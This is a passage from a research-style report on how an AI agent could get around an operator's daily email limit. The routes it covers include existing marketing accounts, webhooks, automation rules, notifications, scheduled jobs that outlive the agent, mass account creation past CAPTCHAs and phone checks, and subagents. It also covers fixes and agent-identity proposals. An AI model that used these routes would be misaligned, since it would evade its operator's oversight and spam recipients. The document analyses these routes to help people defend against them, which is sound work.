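The easiest route for many agents is a marketing account their operator already has. Nobody needs to sign up, and the service has usually finished its checks on new customers. The account may also hold the list and a record of each contact's consent, and have a high sending quota built up over years of careful use.

The agent reaches the account through a connector, software that gives it tools for using another service. Klaviyo's *Connect to the MCP server* requires whoever sets up the connection to be an owner, administrator or manager of the account. Omnisend, another marketing service, has a similar rule. These checks show that a senior person approved the connection, but not that this person approved any particular campaign.

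The following table compares how far the agent would get by each route:

| Route | People reached on the first day | Time to reach all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's limit, one person per email | 50 | 400 days |
| New SES account | 0, unless the addresses are verified | Never, on the same condition |
| Approved SES account, at the reported starting rate | 20,000 | 24 minutes |
| AgentMail, free plan | 100 | 200 days |
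| AgentMail, 1,000 a day and 10,000 a month | 1,000 | Into the second month |
| AgentMail, 15,000 a day | 15,000 | 2 days |
| InboxAPI | 5 | Almost 55 years |
| US texts as a sole proprietor, at T-Mobile's limit | 1,000 | 20 days |
| Existing marketing account | 20,000, if the company's plan covers them | One campaign |

Connectors can also do more than before. An earlier version of Klaviyo's documentation listed a tool for creating a campaign but none for sending it. Scalekit's list now includes a sending tool. Customer.io, a competitor, began letting agents launch campaigns and send newsletters in early May 2026, according to its guide *Update your MCP client*. Existing sessions continued to work, and the connection kept the same address and login. A company that had checked the tools in April and found no way to send a newsletter might not have noticed the change.

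As a safeguard, the agent's first attempt to send through Klaviyo's tool fails and returns instructions for getting the user's approval. The agent then reports that approval in a second call. This should catch an agent that is careless or has misunderstood its task, but it offers less protection against deliberate evasion because the agent, not the user, reports the approval to Klaviyo. Scalekit notes that nobody can undo a campaign once people start receiving it, although another tool can stop any unsent messages.

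The design of a connector affects what the operator can block. Omnisend gives the agent only four tools, and one of them, "execute", runs every kind of operation. The agent uses it both to read a sales report and to send a campaign to the whole list. A counter that records only the tool's name would record both actions identically, and an operator who blocked the tool would lose the reports too.

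Customer.io had a similar all-purpose tool, but later in May 2026 it split it into separate tools for reading, writing and deleting. Operators can now let an agent read freely and require a person's approval for the rest. The writing tool still covers both minor edits and newsletters, so someone who approves dozens of edits a day could easily approve a mailing by mistake.

A company that only wants reports can avoid the problem by making the connection read-only. Omnisend offers this choice when a user authorises the connection. Klaviyo also offers it, but leaves it off by default.

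The mail an agent sends through the company's account isn't always unrequested. If all 20,000 people signed up for the company's newsletter, an agent that sends them an edition has exceeded its operator's limit but may have given them what they asked for. The greater danger is that the agent adds strangers' addresses to the same account. Its message to them would benefit from the reputation the company earned by writing to other people. If enough of them complained, the service could suspend the account, and the company's subscribers would stop getting their newsletter.

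## How can webhooks, forms and notifications send an agent's message?

An operator looking for gaps in a sending limit will probably think of mailing services, because they exist to send mail. Many other systems send messages as a side effect of another action, such as editing a spreadsheet or sharing a document. The small company's agent may need these systems for its normal work, and using them can look nothing like sending an email.

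### Posting through a web address

A webhook is a web address that makes another system act when a program sends data to it. Slack, a chat service for organisations, describes its version in *Sending messages using incoming webhooks*. A user picks a channel, and Slack creates a unique address for it. A program can then send text to that address in an ordinary web request, and Slack posts the text in the channel. An agent that can make web requests, for example by running code, can do this without an email or Slack tool.

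A webhook's address also works as its password. Discord, another chat service, requires a special permission to create a webhook but no login to post through one. An agent that finds a webhook address in the company's files could therefore use it, even if no one intended that. Slack looks for addresses leaked online and cancels them, but this doesn't protect addresses in private files.

A post doesn't necessarily alert everyone in the channel. According to Slack's *Formatting message text*, a program's message notifies all members if it contains the special mention @channel. Slack's *Notify a channel or workspace* adds that people who have paused their notifications won't get an alert. Someone who types the mention in a channel with at least six members has to confirm it first, but the prompt appears in the Slack app, so a web request presumably skips it. Administrators can restrict who uses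 the mention, and for Slack's Enterprise customers, only owners and administrators can use it in channels with 10,000 or more members.

If the company runs a Slack channel with 3,000 customers in it, the agent could notify nearly all of them with one web request while its email count stays at zero. But each Slack webhook posts to one fixed channel, so the agent couldn't use it to message its list of 20,000 email addresses.

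### Rules that send email

An automation platform lets people link programs with rules such as "when this happens, do that". AppSheet, a Google product for building apps with little or no code, has rules that can send email. Google Cloud's *Send Email task* describes a similar feature in Application Integration, a product for connecting business software. The feature can send an email with a custom subject and message to one or more recipients.

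Suppose a colleague at the small company wrote a rule that emails customers whenever their order status changes to "delayed", and the agent has permission to edit the order spreadsheet. If the agent marks 20,000 orders as delayed, the platform sends 20,000 emails. The agent may have made the change in a single tool call, and its log will show only a spreadsheet edit. The rule acts as a confused deputy if the operator never meant the agent to write to those customers.

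The agent could trigger this mailing without knowing that the rule exists, for example by correcting a mistake in the status column. If an agent did want to reach the customers, a rule with fixed wording would be of little use, because the customers would learn only that their orders were late. A rule that copies text from the spreadsheet into the email would be much more useful, because the agent could then write the message by editing the cell.

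### Sending after the agent has stopped

Stored rules and scheduled jobs (programs that a computer runs at set times) can send messages long after the agent has finished. Discord lists scheduled digests and reports among the ordinary uses of its webhooks.

Suppose the agent writes a job that emails 500 people from its list of 20,000 every night through one of the company's other accounts. The job would reach the whole list in 40 nights. Neither a per-run nor a daily counter would count any of these messages, and the job would keep running even if the operator shut the agent down.

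The delay also makes the messages harder to trace. Someone who investigates a complaint might check the agent's log for the night of the mailing and find that the agent wasn't running. The sending system's records may not name the agent either. When users create an integration in Google Cloud, they select a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person. Several people or agents may have edited the integrations that use that account.

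Unlike an immediate mailing, a scheduled one gives the operator a chance to stop it before anyone receives it. To do so, the operator has to check what the agent has scheduled as well as what it has sent.

### Notifications from trusted companies

Online services often email one person because another person did something. A calendar sends invitations, a document editor tells people when someone shares a file with them, and a code-hosting site alerts people mentioned in a comment. A help desk confirms that it has received a support request. The user decides who gets the email and often supplies some of its text, but the service sends it.

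An easily overlooked setting can determine whether a notification goes out. When a program shares a file through Google Drive, Google emails the new reader by default, and the program can add its own message, according to Google's *Method: permissions.create*. Google Calendar doesn't send notifications about new events by default, but Google's *Events: insert* warns that some emails might still go out when notifications are off.

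The agent's log records the action that led to the message:

| What the agent does | What its log records | What other people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Posts to a webhook | A web request | A chat message |
| Changes a row that a rule watches | A spreadsheet edit | An email from the automation platform |
| Creates an event with guests | A new calendar event | Invitations |
| Shares a file | A new permission | An email, possibly with a custom message |
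| Mentions someone on a code-hosting site | A new comment | An alert from the site |
| Submits a support request | A completed form | A confirmation from the help desk |

To count these messages, an operator would have to know which actions in each tool make another system message someone. Even then, a log entry such as "new calendar event" might not show whether the event had two guests or 200.

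Mailbox providers have good reason to let notifications through their spam filters. A notification passes the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks because it comes from the company named as its sender. *Support Ticket #1*, a recipient's account of a flood of support emails, describes a suspicious message from Discord's support address that passed all three checks. The company's domain also has a long history of sending mail that people want, and blocking it would block genuine invitations and confirmations.

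The agent's operator may not even suffer for the complaints, which damage the reputation of the company that sent the notification instead.

### What people have done with these systems

People, not AI agents, chose to carry out the best-documented abuse of these routes. The cases still show how many messages the systems will carry and which checks fail.

Contact forms let visitors write to a website's owner without knowing an email address. *AkiraBot*, an April 2025 study by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that advertised search-engine services through these forms and through chat windows on small businesses' websites. The program copied text from each site and gave it to an OpenAI model, which wrote a message that mentioned what the business did. People chose the targets and built the software that submitted the forms.

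SentinelLABS examined logs that listed more than 420,000 targeted domains in total. The logs from January 2025 alone recorded more than 80,000 successful submissions and about 11,000 failures, so the forms' checks against automated submissions did little to stop the program. Because the model wrote a new message for each site, filters couldn't catch the messages by looking for repeated wording. SentinelLABS suggested blocking the advertised web addresses instead. OpenAI disabled the key that gave the program access to its model.

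Each contact form submission reaches only one business, so an agent would need 20,000 submissions to reach 20,000 businesses. But it could make them all from a script, and none would count toward a limit on its email tool.

Google's automation product, Application Integration, gave senders more choice over who received their messages. In December 2025, the security company Check Point published *Phishing Campaign Leverages Trusted Google Cloud Automation Capabilities to Evade Detection*, which reported that criminals trying to steal passwords had sent 9,394 emails to about 3,200 customers in 14 days. All the emails came from a genuine Google address and imitated routine alerts about voicemail and shared files. Check Point inferred from the emails' features that the attackers had used the product's Send Email task. Google confirmed that people had misused the email feature and said that nobody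 had broken into its systems.

That is about 670 emails a day, well below the 2,000 that Google allows a single Workspace user. Check Point probably counted only the mail its own products saw, so the campaign may have been larger. Even so, the attackers seem to have gained more from Google's name than from extra sending capacity. ThaiCERT's *New Phishing Campaign Abuses Google Cloud Features to Send Highly Convincing Emails* (2026) explains that the genuine sender address got the emails past spam filters and checks on the sender's domain.

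KrebsOnSecurity's *Email Bombs Exploit Lax Authentication in Zendesk* (2025) describes the third case, in which the security journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of support confirmations within a few hours. They came from hundreds of companies that used Zendesk, a help-desk service. Those companies let anyone submit a request without signing in, and the abusers entered Krebs's email address on the requests. Each company then sent him a confirmation from its own domain, with a subject line the abusers had written. Some subject lines warned of an invented police investigation, and others were insults.

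Zendesk said it limited how quickly people could create requests, but the limits didn't stop the flood. It described the abuse as "distributed, many-against-one". If 300 companies each send ten confirmations, each company may notice nothing unusual, but the recipient gets 3,000 emails.

The same weakness also lets one sender reach many recipients. In late January 2026, abusers worked through long lists of addresses and created a fake request for each, according to TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users*. Zendesk announced new safety features, but another wave followed. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* lists subject lines including fake legal notices and an offer of a free Discord subscription. Malwarebytes couldn't tell what the senders wanted.

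An agent could presumably use an open help desk in the same way. It would have to submit the form once for each recipient, but the emails would contain the agent's text under another company's name, and its operator's email counter would not count them.

### What the fixes cost

The companies responded by restricting who could receive a message, how many messages a customer could send, or what the messages could contain, and each restriction made ordinary work harder for some people.

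In early 2026, Google moved Application Integration's mail to a separate domain and introduced a quota based on each project's email activity over the previous 90 days, according to *Domain migration for Application Integration Email Task*, a notice to paying customers. The new domain lets mail filters treat automated messages differently from Google's other mail, but customers had to update their filters or risk losing genuine alerts. The quota should stop a project that has sent little email from suddenly sending thousands of messages. It offers less protection against an agent in a project that already emails thousands of customers, and a growing business has to ask Google's support team for a higher quota.

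Google set a stricter rule for AppSheet, described in *Sending out of domain email from automations not supported*. New users can send automated emails only to addresses in their own organisation's domains, and those who log in with a public address, such as a Gmail account, can email only themselves. The rule took effect on 4 May 2026, but Google exempted anyone who already had an AppSheet account or belonged to an older Workspace organisation. A company with an older account can therefore still use an automation to email 20,000 customers.

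The restriction prevents new users from sending some simple, harmless emails. One person replying to Google's *Disabling out-of-domain automation emails for improved security* (2026) had valued being able to send someone a PDF by pressing a button. Palatucci reported in *Sending email automation dont work* that AppSheet had removed outside recipients from automated emails even though the account had an Enterprise plan. Google offers exemptions to customers who contact its support team.

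Another reply to Google's announcement suggested a workaround in which the automation rule calls a webhook at an outside email service, which then sends the message. This doesn't necessarily defeat the purpose of the restriction, because the outside service may have spam checks that a simple automation rule lacks.

Zendesk first advised companies to remove the parts of their automatic replies that repeat a request's title and description (*How to effectively prevent and block spam tickets received from anonymous users*). The replies can then no longer pass on a stranger's message, although people can still create fake requests. A small drawback is that genuine customers get a confirmation that doesn't remind them what they asked.

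In March 2026, Zendesk began holding requests from people who hadn't signed in until they clicked a link in a verification email. The usual automatic replies go out only after the click, or after a member of staff releases the request (Zendesk, 2026). An agent that entered 20,000 addresses could still trigger 20,000 verification emails, but their standard wording would not include its message. The check covers web forms and some requests from other software, but not requests that arrive by phone, by chat or at a support email address.

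Many of Zendesk's customers objected. Tommy12 (2026) asked for a way to turn the feature off in *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, and dozens of replies followed. Some companies expected people to ignore the extra email, leaving staff to release genuine requests by hand. Others complained that they had only about a week to prepare. Zendesk added an option to turn verification off on 19 March, but warned that it might turn it back on if it detected an attack. A product manager wrote in Tommy12's thread that the typical sign of an attack was a flood of anonymous requests with many different email addresses.

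One company in the thread had told Zendesk that a script could create more than 6,000 user accounts, each of which triggered a welcome email. It wanted Zendesk to limit how quickly anyone could create accounts rather than verify every request. The company was an email provider, and customers who asked for help because they couldn't get into their email would be unable to click a verification link.

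## What stops an agent from opening new accounts?

A new account usually comes with its own sending allowance. If the small company's agent had 400 accounts and sent 50 messages a day from each, it could reach all 20,000 people on its list in one day without any account exceeding the operator's limit.

Websites screen new sign-ups by looking at where the connection comes from, setting puzzles, texting a code to a phone, and sometimes asking for payment or proof of identity. Many then restrict the account for its first days or weeks. US law also bans automated sign-ups for accounts that send unlawful commercial email. An agent might avoid some checks by hiring a person to open the accounts.

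### Network addresses

Every visitor to a website has an IP address, a number that identifies their network connection. A site can refuse addresses with a record of abuse, or all addresses that belong to data centres, where a lot of automated traffic originates. Most honest users never notice this check. But users of the same office network or privacy service often share an address, so one abuser can get the others blocked.

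Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that address reputation isn't enough on its own because bots can easily change addresses. They set up test websites with defences including puzzles and Cloudflare's free bot protection, and told six AI agents to fill in a form on each. Some of the agents got past every defence.

The researchers could still distinguish all six agents from human visitors, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, the web request and the browser. Attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. However, the human data came from the researchers' own computers. A busy site receives visits from a much wider range of devices, so catching agents there without also blocking people might be harder.

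An agent running on a computer in the company's office has an ordinary business IP address, so a block on data-centre addresses wouldn't stop it. If it opened 400 accounts from there in a day, the number of sign-ups would probably lead to its detection.

### Puzzles and hidden scores

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, such as picking out every picture that contains a bus. It takes honest users some time and turns a few of them away. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test with 20 kinds of puzzle, people succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model.

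Later results depend heavily on the puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which often shows a grid of pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 succeeded 28% of the time, largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles expired. Roundtable sells bot detection, so it benefits if customers stop trusting puzzles, but *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported even higher scores. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved some older logic puzzles every time, and leading models solved a harder kind 80–90% of the time.

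Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 46% on the eight kinds of puzzle that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose for *CaptchaMind*, and other general-purpose models did about as well or worse. The hard part was comparing small visual details. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on 16,000 generated examples averaged 83% and solved 71% of puzzles from real websites. Newer models have since replaced all the general-purpose ones tested, so current agents can probably do better.

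An agent doesn't need a high success rate if the site lets it try again. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of success, only about 6% of sign-ups would fail three times in a row.

Paid services also solve puzzles for other people's software, using programs, human workers or both. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these services on login forms. All seven passed every trial of reCAPTCHA v2. Six also handled Cloudflare's Turnstile, a check that runs mostly in the background, and passed every trial. Prices ranged from 10 cents to $5 per 1,000 solutions, so 400 would cost at most $2.

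The services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and instead scores each visit from 0 to 1, based on signs such as browser state and the visitor's behaviour. By default, a site accepts visits that score above 0.5. The services reached that score in 23% of trials on average, and three of the seven never did. Ousat and colleagues found reCAPTCHA v3 on two-thirds of the roughly 36,000 popular websites where they detected one of four common defences.

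An account's history made a large difference. Two of the agents failed all 20 of their attempts at reCAPTCHA v3 with a newly created Google account, but passed at least 18 out of 20 with an established account and its browsing history.

An agent that starts with no accounts may therefore have trouble looking trustworthy enough to open its first, while one working in an employee's browser may already look like a trusted customer. But Ousat and colleagues tested logins on their own websites, a few at a time, and did not establish whether one trusted account could support 400 sign-ups elsewhere.

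Hidden scores save honest users from solving puzzles, but can be harder to appeal. A person who fails a puzzle can try another, while someone whose browser or account looks unusual may never learn why the site turned them away.

Sometimes the agent itself refuses. In the tests by Ousat and colleagues, Perplexity's Comet browser refused to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. But when hCaptcha, a company that sells CAPTCHA puzzles, tested several agents on abusive tasks, it reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas completed 16 of 19 and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use completed all 18.

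### The price of a phone number

In phone verification, a site texts a code to a phone number and the new user types it back. An honest user spends a few seconds on this and has to share their number. It also makes signing up depend on the phone network. According to heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp*, Russian carriers began blocking the texts and calls that deliver codes for the two apps, so people with working phones could have trouble signing up.

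Phone verification works against mass sign-ups only if phone numbers are hard to get in bulk. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek and colleagues (2025) found a thriving market in which sellers receive verification codes on numbers they control and pass the codes to buyers. They created the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track prices in this market across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

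They identified 17 sellers and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that they then chose sellers whose prices and stock were openly available and whose codes were of similar quality. A program collects the price and the number of codes on offer every day, for each combination of country and platform. The index weights each price by the stock behind it:

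average price = (*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

where *p* is a seller's price and *s* is the number of codes that seller has available. If one seller offered 900 codes at 10 cents and another offered 100 at 50 cents, the average would be 14 cents. The weighting stops a small, expensive seller from distorting the figure.

The following averages come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The country figures cover the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies each price by 400.

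| Platform or country | Average price of one code | 400 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 | $32 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $40 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $44 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $48 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $356 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $408 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 | $32 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 | $40 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | $104 |
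| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $1,296 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $1,972 |

Codes are cheap partly because a seller can use one SIM card, the chip that gives a phone its number, on hundreds of platforms. Sales of codes for popular apps cover the cost of the card, so most of the revenue from the other platforms is profit.

Numbers cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers must show photo identification. Honest customers face the same prices and ID checks, but someone who needs one number will notice them far less than a seller who needs thousands. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggested to Reuters that numbers for WhatsApp and Telegram may be expensive because those platforms vet sign-ups more strictly. Reuters's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) gave a price of about $3 for a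 US number on WhatsApp and 8 cents for one on X.

The researchers also examined prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, and found average increases of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps show the user's phone number, so anyone who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another's election. They attribute the increases to demand from influence campaigns. The difference between platforms fits that explanation, but no one can identify the buyers from prices alone.

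At 10 cents each, codes for the agent's 400 accounts would cost at least $40, and more if some codes didn't produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the agent paid 10 cents for every attempt, even failed ones, 400 accounts would cost about $190 at the lower rate and $44 at the higher one.

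Much of that gap comes from differences between types of phone number. Platforms recognise and block many of the cheap virtual numbers that companies sell to businesses in bulk, but numbers from ordinary SIM cards are much harder to tell from a real customer's. Some platforms also ban a network address after a failed registration. WhatsApp told Reuters that it uses technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers, so an account that passes the phone check may still be banned soon afterwards.

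### Action against SIM farms

In October 2025, investigators from Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland, working with the EU police agency Europol, shut down a network that rented out phone numbers for opening fake accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reported seven arrests and said the numbers belonged to people registered in more than 80 countries.

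Police seized five servers, 40,000 active SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, which each hold many cards. Investigators attributed more than 3,200 fraud cases and €4.5 million in losses to the network, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. CyberScoop reported that investigators had frozen $833,000 and traced more than 49 million accounts to the network.

That would be about 1,225 accounts for each card the police seized, although the network had probably used many others before the raid. Either way, the network had enough phone numbers to open millions of accounts.

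Governments can try to make these businesses harder to run. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against these collections of cards, known as SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers. Some sellers in Russia kept supplying numbers from other countries, which an agent could use just as well on any platform that accepts foreign numbers.

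### Payment and identity checks

If a site charges for each account, the agent can't avoid that cost by finding cheaper codes. Even a $1 fee would raise the price of 400 accounts from $40 to $440. A card payment also links the account to a customer whom a bank has usually checked. The drawback is that honest users must also pay the fee and have a card.

Other services ask for an identity document, often with a photograph of the person holding it. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. Many people dislike handing these over. When age checks under the UK's Online Safety Act began in July 2025, most objections concerned privacy, according to Analysys Mason's *The UK's new age verification law could benefit mobile network operators* (2025).

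Identity checks stopped every model in an early test. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without human control. One task simulated signing up for a cloud computing account, including the email and text-message codes. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, but all of them failed a simple identity check. AISI expected newer image generators to improve the results substantially.

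AISI later reported rapid progress on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These success rates combine many skills, so they don't show how often the models passed an identity check. The tasks were also simplified versions of real ones. In *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment with working email agents, people still had to help set up the accounts.

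If the operator supplies the company's real details, an agent may pass an identity check without faking anything. The service would still know who is responsible, and it could apply one sending limit to all the accounts in that company's name, even if there were 400 of them. A phone check can't reliably link the accounts this way, because each may have a different number.

The rules for financial identity checks don't yet fit agents well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents that buy and sell, notes that these rules assume a human account holder. If an agent controls a payment account, it is unclear whether the customer is the operator or the company that made the model.

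### Restrictions on new accounts

Many services limit what a new account can do until it has existed for a while or built up a good record. AgentMail, for example, limits agents that register themselves to ten emails a day. These limits delay honest newcomers, who may have to wait a week before posting, or request a higher quota before sending their first newsletter.

A waiting period alone does little to stop an agent that has no urgent deadline. All 400 accounts can wait at the same time, so a seven-day rule delays the whole group by only seven days. A low quota also limits volume. At ten messages a day each, 400 accounts could send 4,000 messages a day and would need five days to cover the list. AgentMail's rule is much stronger. It lets an unverified agent write only to the person named at sign-up, so 400 unverified accounts would still reach none of the strangers on the list.

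Some sellers offer existing accounts, which may let a buyer skip the waiting period. The $40 doesn't cover these accounts, because COTSI tracks the price of codes. Quotas that depend on an account's conduct are harder to satisfy in advance. An account may never qualify for a larger quota if recipients complain about its first messages.

### A log from a self-described agent

Most of this evidence concerns one check at a time. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published on 2 September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier shared a letter describing an attempt to get past many checks in a single day. The sender, who signed as "Tenner", claimed to be an autonomous agent running on Anthropic's Claude. It reportedly had a server, $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10.

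Its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. According to the letter, identity checks did not stop it once in 20 hours, because it ran into other barriers first:

| Barrier | What the letter reported |
|---|---|
| Puzzles | Stopped sign-ups at Substack, four servers of the social network Mastodon and most servers of Lemmy, a discussion network |
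| Network address | GitHub refused its data-centre address, and Hacker News let it register but hid its posts from others |
| Account age | A Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old |
| Payment delays | Stripe, PayPal and three other services would not release money for about two days |
| Computing power | Reddit's sign-up page needed a full web browser, which did not fit in the server's memory |

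The order of the barriers explains much of this result. An agent that can't get past the puzzle never reaches the identity check, so the log isn't evidence that identity checks are weak. The conditions also made some barriers look stronger than they usually are. A two-day payment delay stops an agent with a 24-hour deadline but would hardly matter to one with a month. A larger server could have run the browser that Reddit required.

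An agent may not have done all this by itself. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both letters he had published read like AI writing. An AI could have written the text even if a person had directed the experiment. The letter linked to a list of the sites and what blocked the sender at each one, so other researchers could check those claims without knowing who had made them.

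The second letter was about sign-up forms on Lemmy. Its sender, also a self-described agent, reported contacting 497 servers and getting a response from 477, of which 257 required a written application. Eight of those applications contained an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow, revealing that it was an AI. One server had hidden the instruction in characters that don't appear on the screen.

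This sort of trap puts almost no burden on honest users. But as the sender conceded in the letter, it works only on agents that follow instructions they find on a web page, and anyone who knows about the trap can avoid it. The sender said it had not applied to any of the servers.

### Should agents have their own way in?

Tenner complained that websites offer no separate way in for bots that identify themselves. It said it had begun every post by stating that it was an AI, and that sites refused it just as they would a bot that didn't say so. It argued in the letter that agents have every reason to hide what they are if honesty never helps.

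Fayolle and colleagues note that well-behaved crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, often identify themselves in their requests, which makes them easy to block. An agent that imitates an ordinary browser avoids this kind of block.

Site owners have reasons to refuse both kinds. Andrea Griffiths of the code-hosting site GitHub reports in *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* that most of the software maintainers she talks to want to "close the door" on contributions written by agents. Their volunteers would otherwise have to review a lot of poor work. A label would identify the AI contributions but wouldn't give the volunteers more time to review them.

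Nicholas Tindle, who helps maintain the AutoGPT software project, prefers to let agents contribute openly, on strict terms. Contributions must follow a template and pass automated tests. The contributor must also sign a legal agreement through a browser login. Agents are currently bad at this, and most people wouldn't want an agent to do it for them, so a person has to take responsibility for the work. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the contribution.

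Email providers for agents, such as AgentMail and Atomic Mail, already work similarly. The small company's agent would gain little from 400 accounts there if each had a low quota.

One of Schneier's readers suggested letting bots skip the puzzle if they paid $0.00001 or did a small amount of computing. That might cover the cost of serving a page, but at that price 400 sign-ups would cost less than half a cent. To deter mass sign-ups, the fee would have to be far higher, and honest agents would have to pay it too.

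Several recent proposals would give agents a verifiable identity instead of a label they write themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adapts the banks' phrase to "Know Your Agent" and divides it into five checks:

- Identity covers who operates the agent and which legal person stands behind it.
- Capability covers what the agent claims to do and which model and tools it uses.
- Authority covers the accounts and permissions it holds, and its spending limits.
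- Provenance covers the evidence that connects an action to a user's instruction or an organisation's policy.
- Recourse covers who can pause the agent, withdraw its access or put things right.

For mass messaging, the most important check is identifying the legal person behind an account, because a mailing service could then apply one limit to all of a company's accounts. The other checks would help the service decide how high to set that limit and whom to contact if recipients complained.

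Someone also has to verify the answers. *KYA* (2026) describes software that does part of this with digital signatures, which let an outsider check an agent's identity and the record of its actions rather than just trust its operator.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes compulsory registration for every agent that does consequential work. Each agent's entry would link it to an identified legal person and to the documents that define what it may do, and others could check the entry before dealing with the agent. The benefit depends on how many agents register, so the paper favours requiring registration from the start, before many unregistered agents are in use.

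An unregistered agent could still fill in the ordinary sign-up form as if it were a person. To enforce the rule, a website would have to recognise such an agent or ask every human visitor to prove who they are. Results from Fayolle and colleagues suggest that recognition is possible, at least for the six agents they tested. But a site that blocked every agent it recognised would also block one opening a single account at a customer's request.

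## Can an agent get other agents to send for it?

An agent that can't open 400 accounts may be able to use agents that already have them. It could start helpers of its own, ask other agents in the same company, or write to agents that belong to strangers. The message then counts against a different limit depending on who sends it:

| Who sends the message | Operator's limit that counts it | Provider's limit that counts it |
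|---|---|---|
| A helper the agent started | The helper's own, if it has one | The company account's, if the helpers share it |
| Another of the company's agents | The other agent's | The other agent's account, plus any limit on the whole organisation |
| A stranger's agent | The stranger's, if there is one | The stranger's account |

In each case, the first agent's counter records at most its request. With a limit of 50 emails a day per agent, 400 agents can send 20,000 a day between them.

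### Helpers the agent starts itself

Many agents can start subagents, which are other agents that each do part of a task. If the operator's software counts messages separately for each run, every subagent's count starts at zero, much as the second robot in Armstrong's example escaped a penalty that measured only the first. The small company's agent could divide its 20,000 addresses among 400 subagents, each sending no more than 50 emails.

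However, helpers often share one email account. On a Google Workspace account, the first 40 helpers would use up the daily limit of 2,000 outside recipients and the other 360 would get errors, so the mailing would take ten days instead of one. Helpers are also easier to notice than most intermediaries because they run in the operator's own software.

### Other agents in the same company

A company might run separate agents for sales, support and invoices. Ten agents, each limited to 50 emails a day, could together send 500 a day and finish the list in 40 days. Asking a single agent with access to the marketing account would be much quicker, because it could send one campaign to everybody. The request doesn't have to mention the first agent's limit, so the other agent may treat it as an ordinary task.

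An agent might still notice that the team as a whole was contacting too many people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied a similar problem by comparing single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

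The teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a team safer or less safe.

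Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points when the researchers accounted for testing, discovery of failures and attempted fixes. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

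In a mass mailing, ten agents could each send 50 emails without any of them adding up the total. But none of the experiments involved sending messages to anyone outside the team, and all of them used Claude models, so they don't show how often this would happen. Agents in the teams tended to keep to their assigned work, which could sometimes prevent a mass mailing. For example, an invoice agent might refuse to send marketing emails because that isn't its job.

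Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably make the teams safer. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, together with making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and giving it the power to change any part. The equivalent for the small company would be an agent responsible for the total number of people contacted.

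### A relay of strangers' agents

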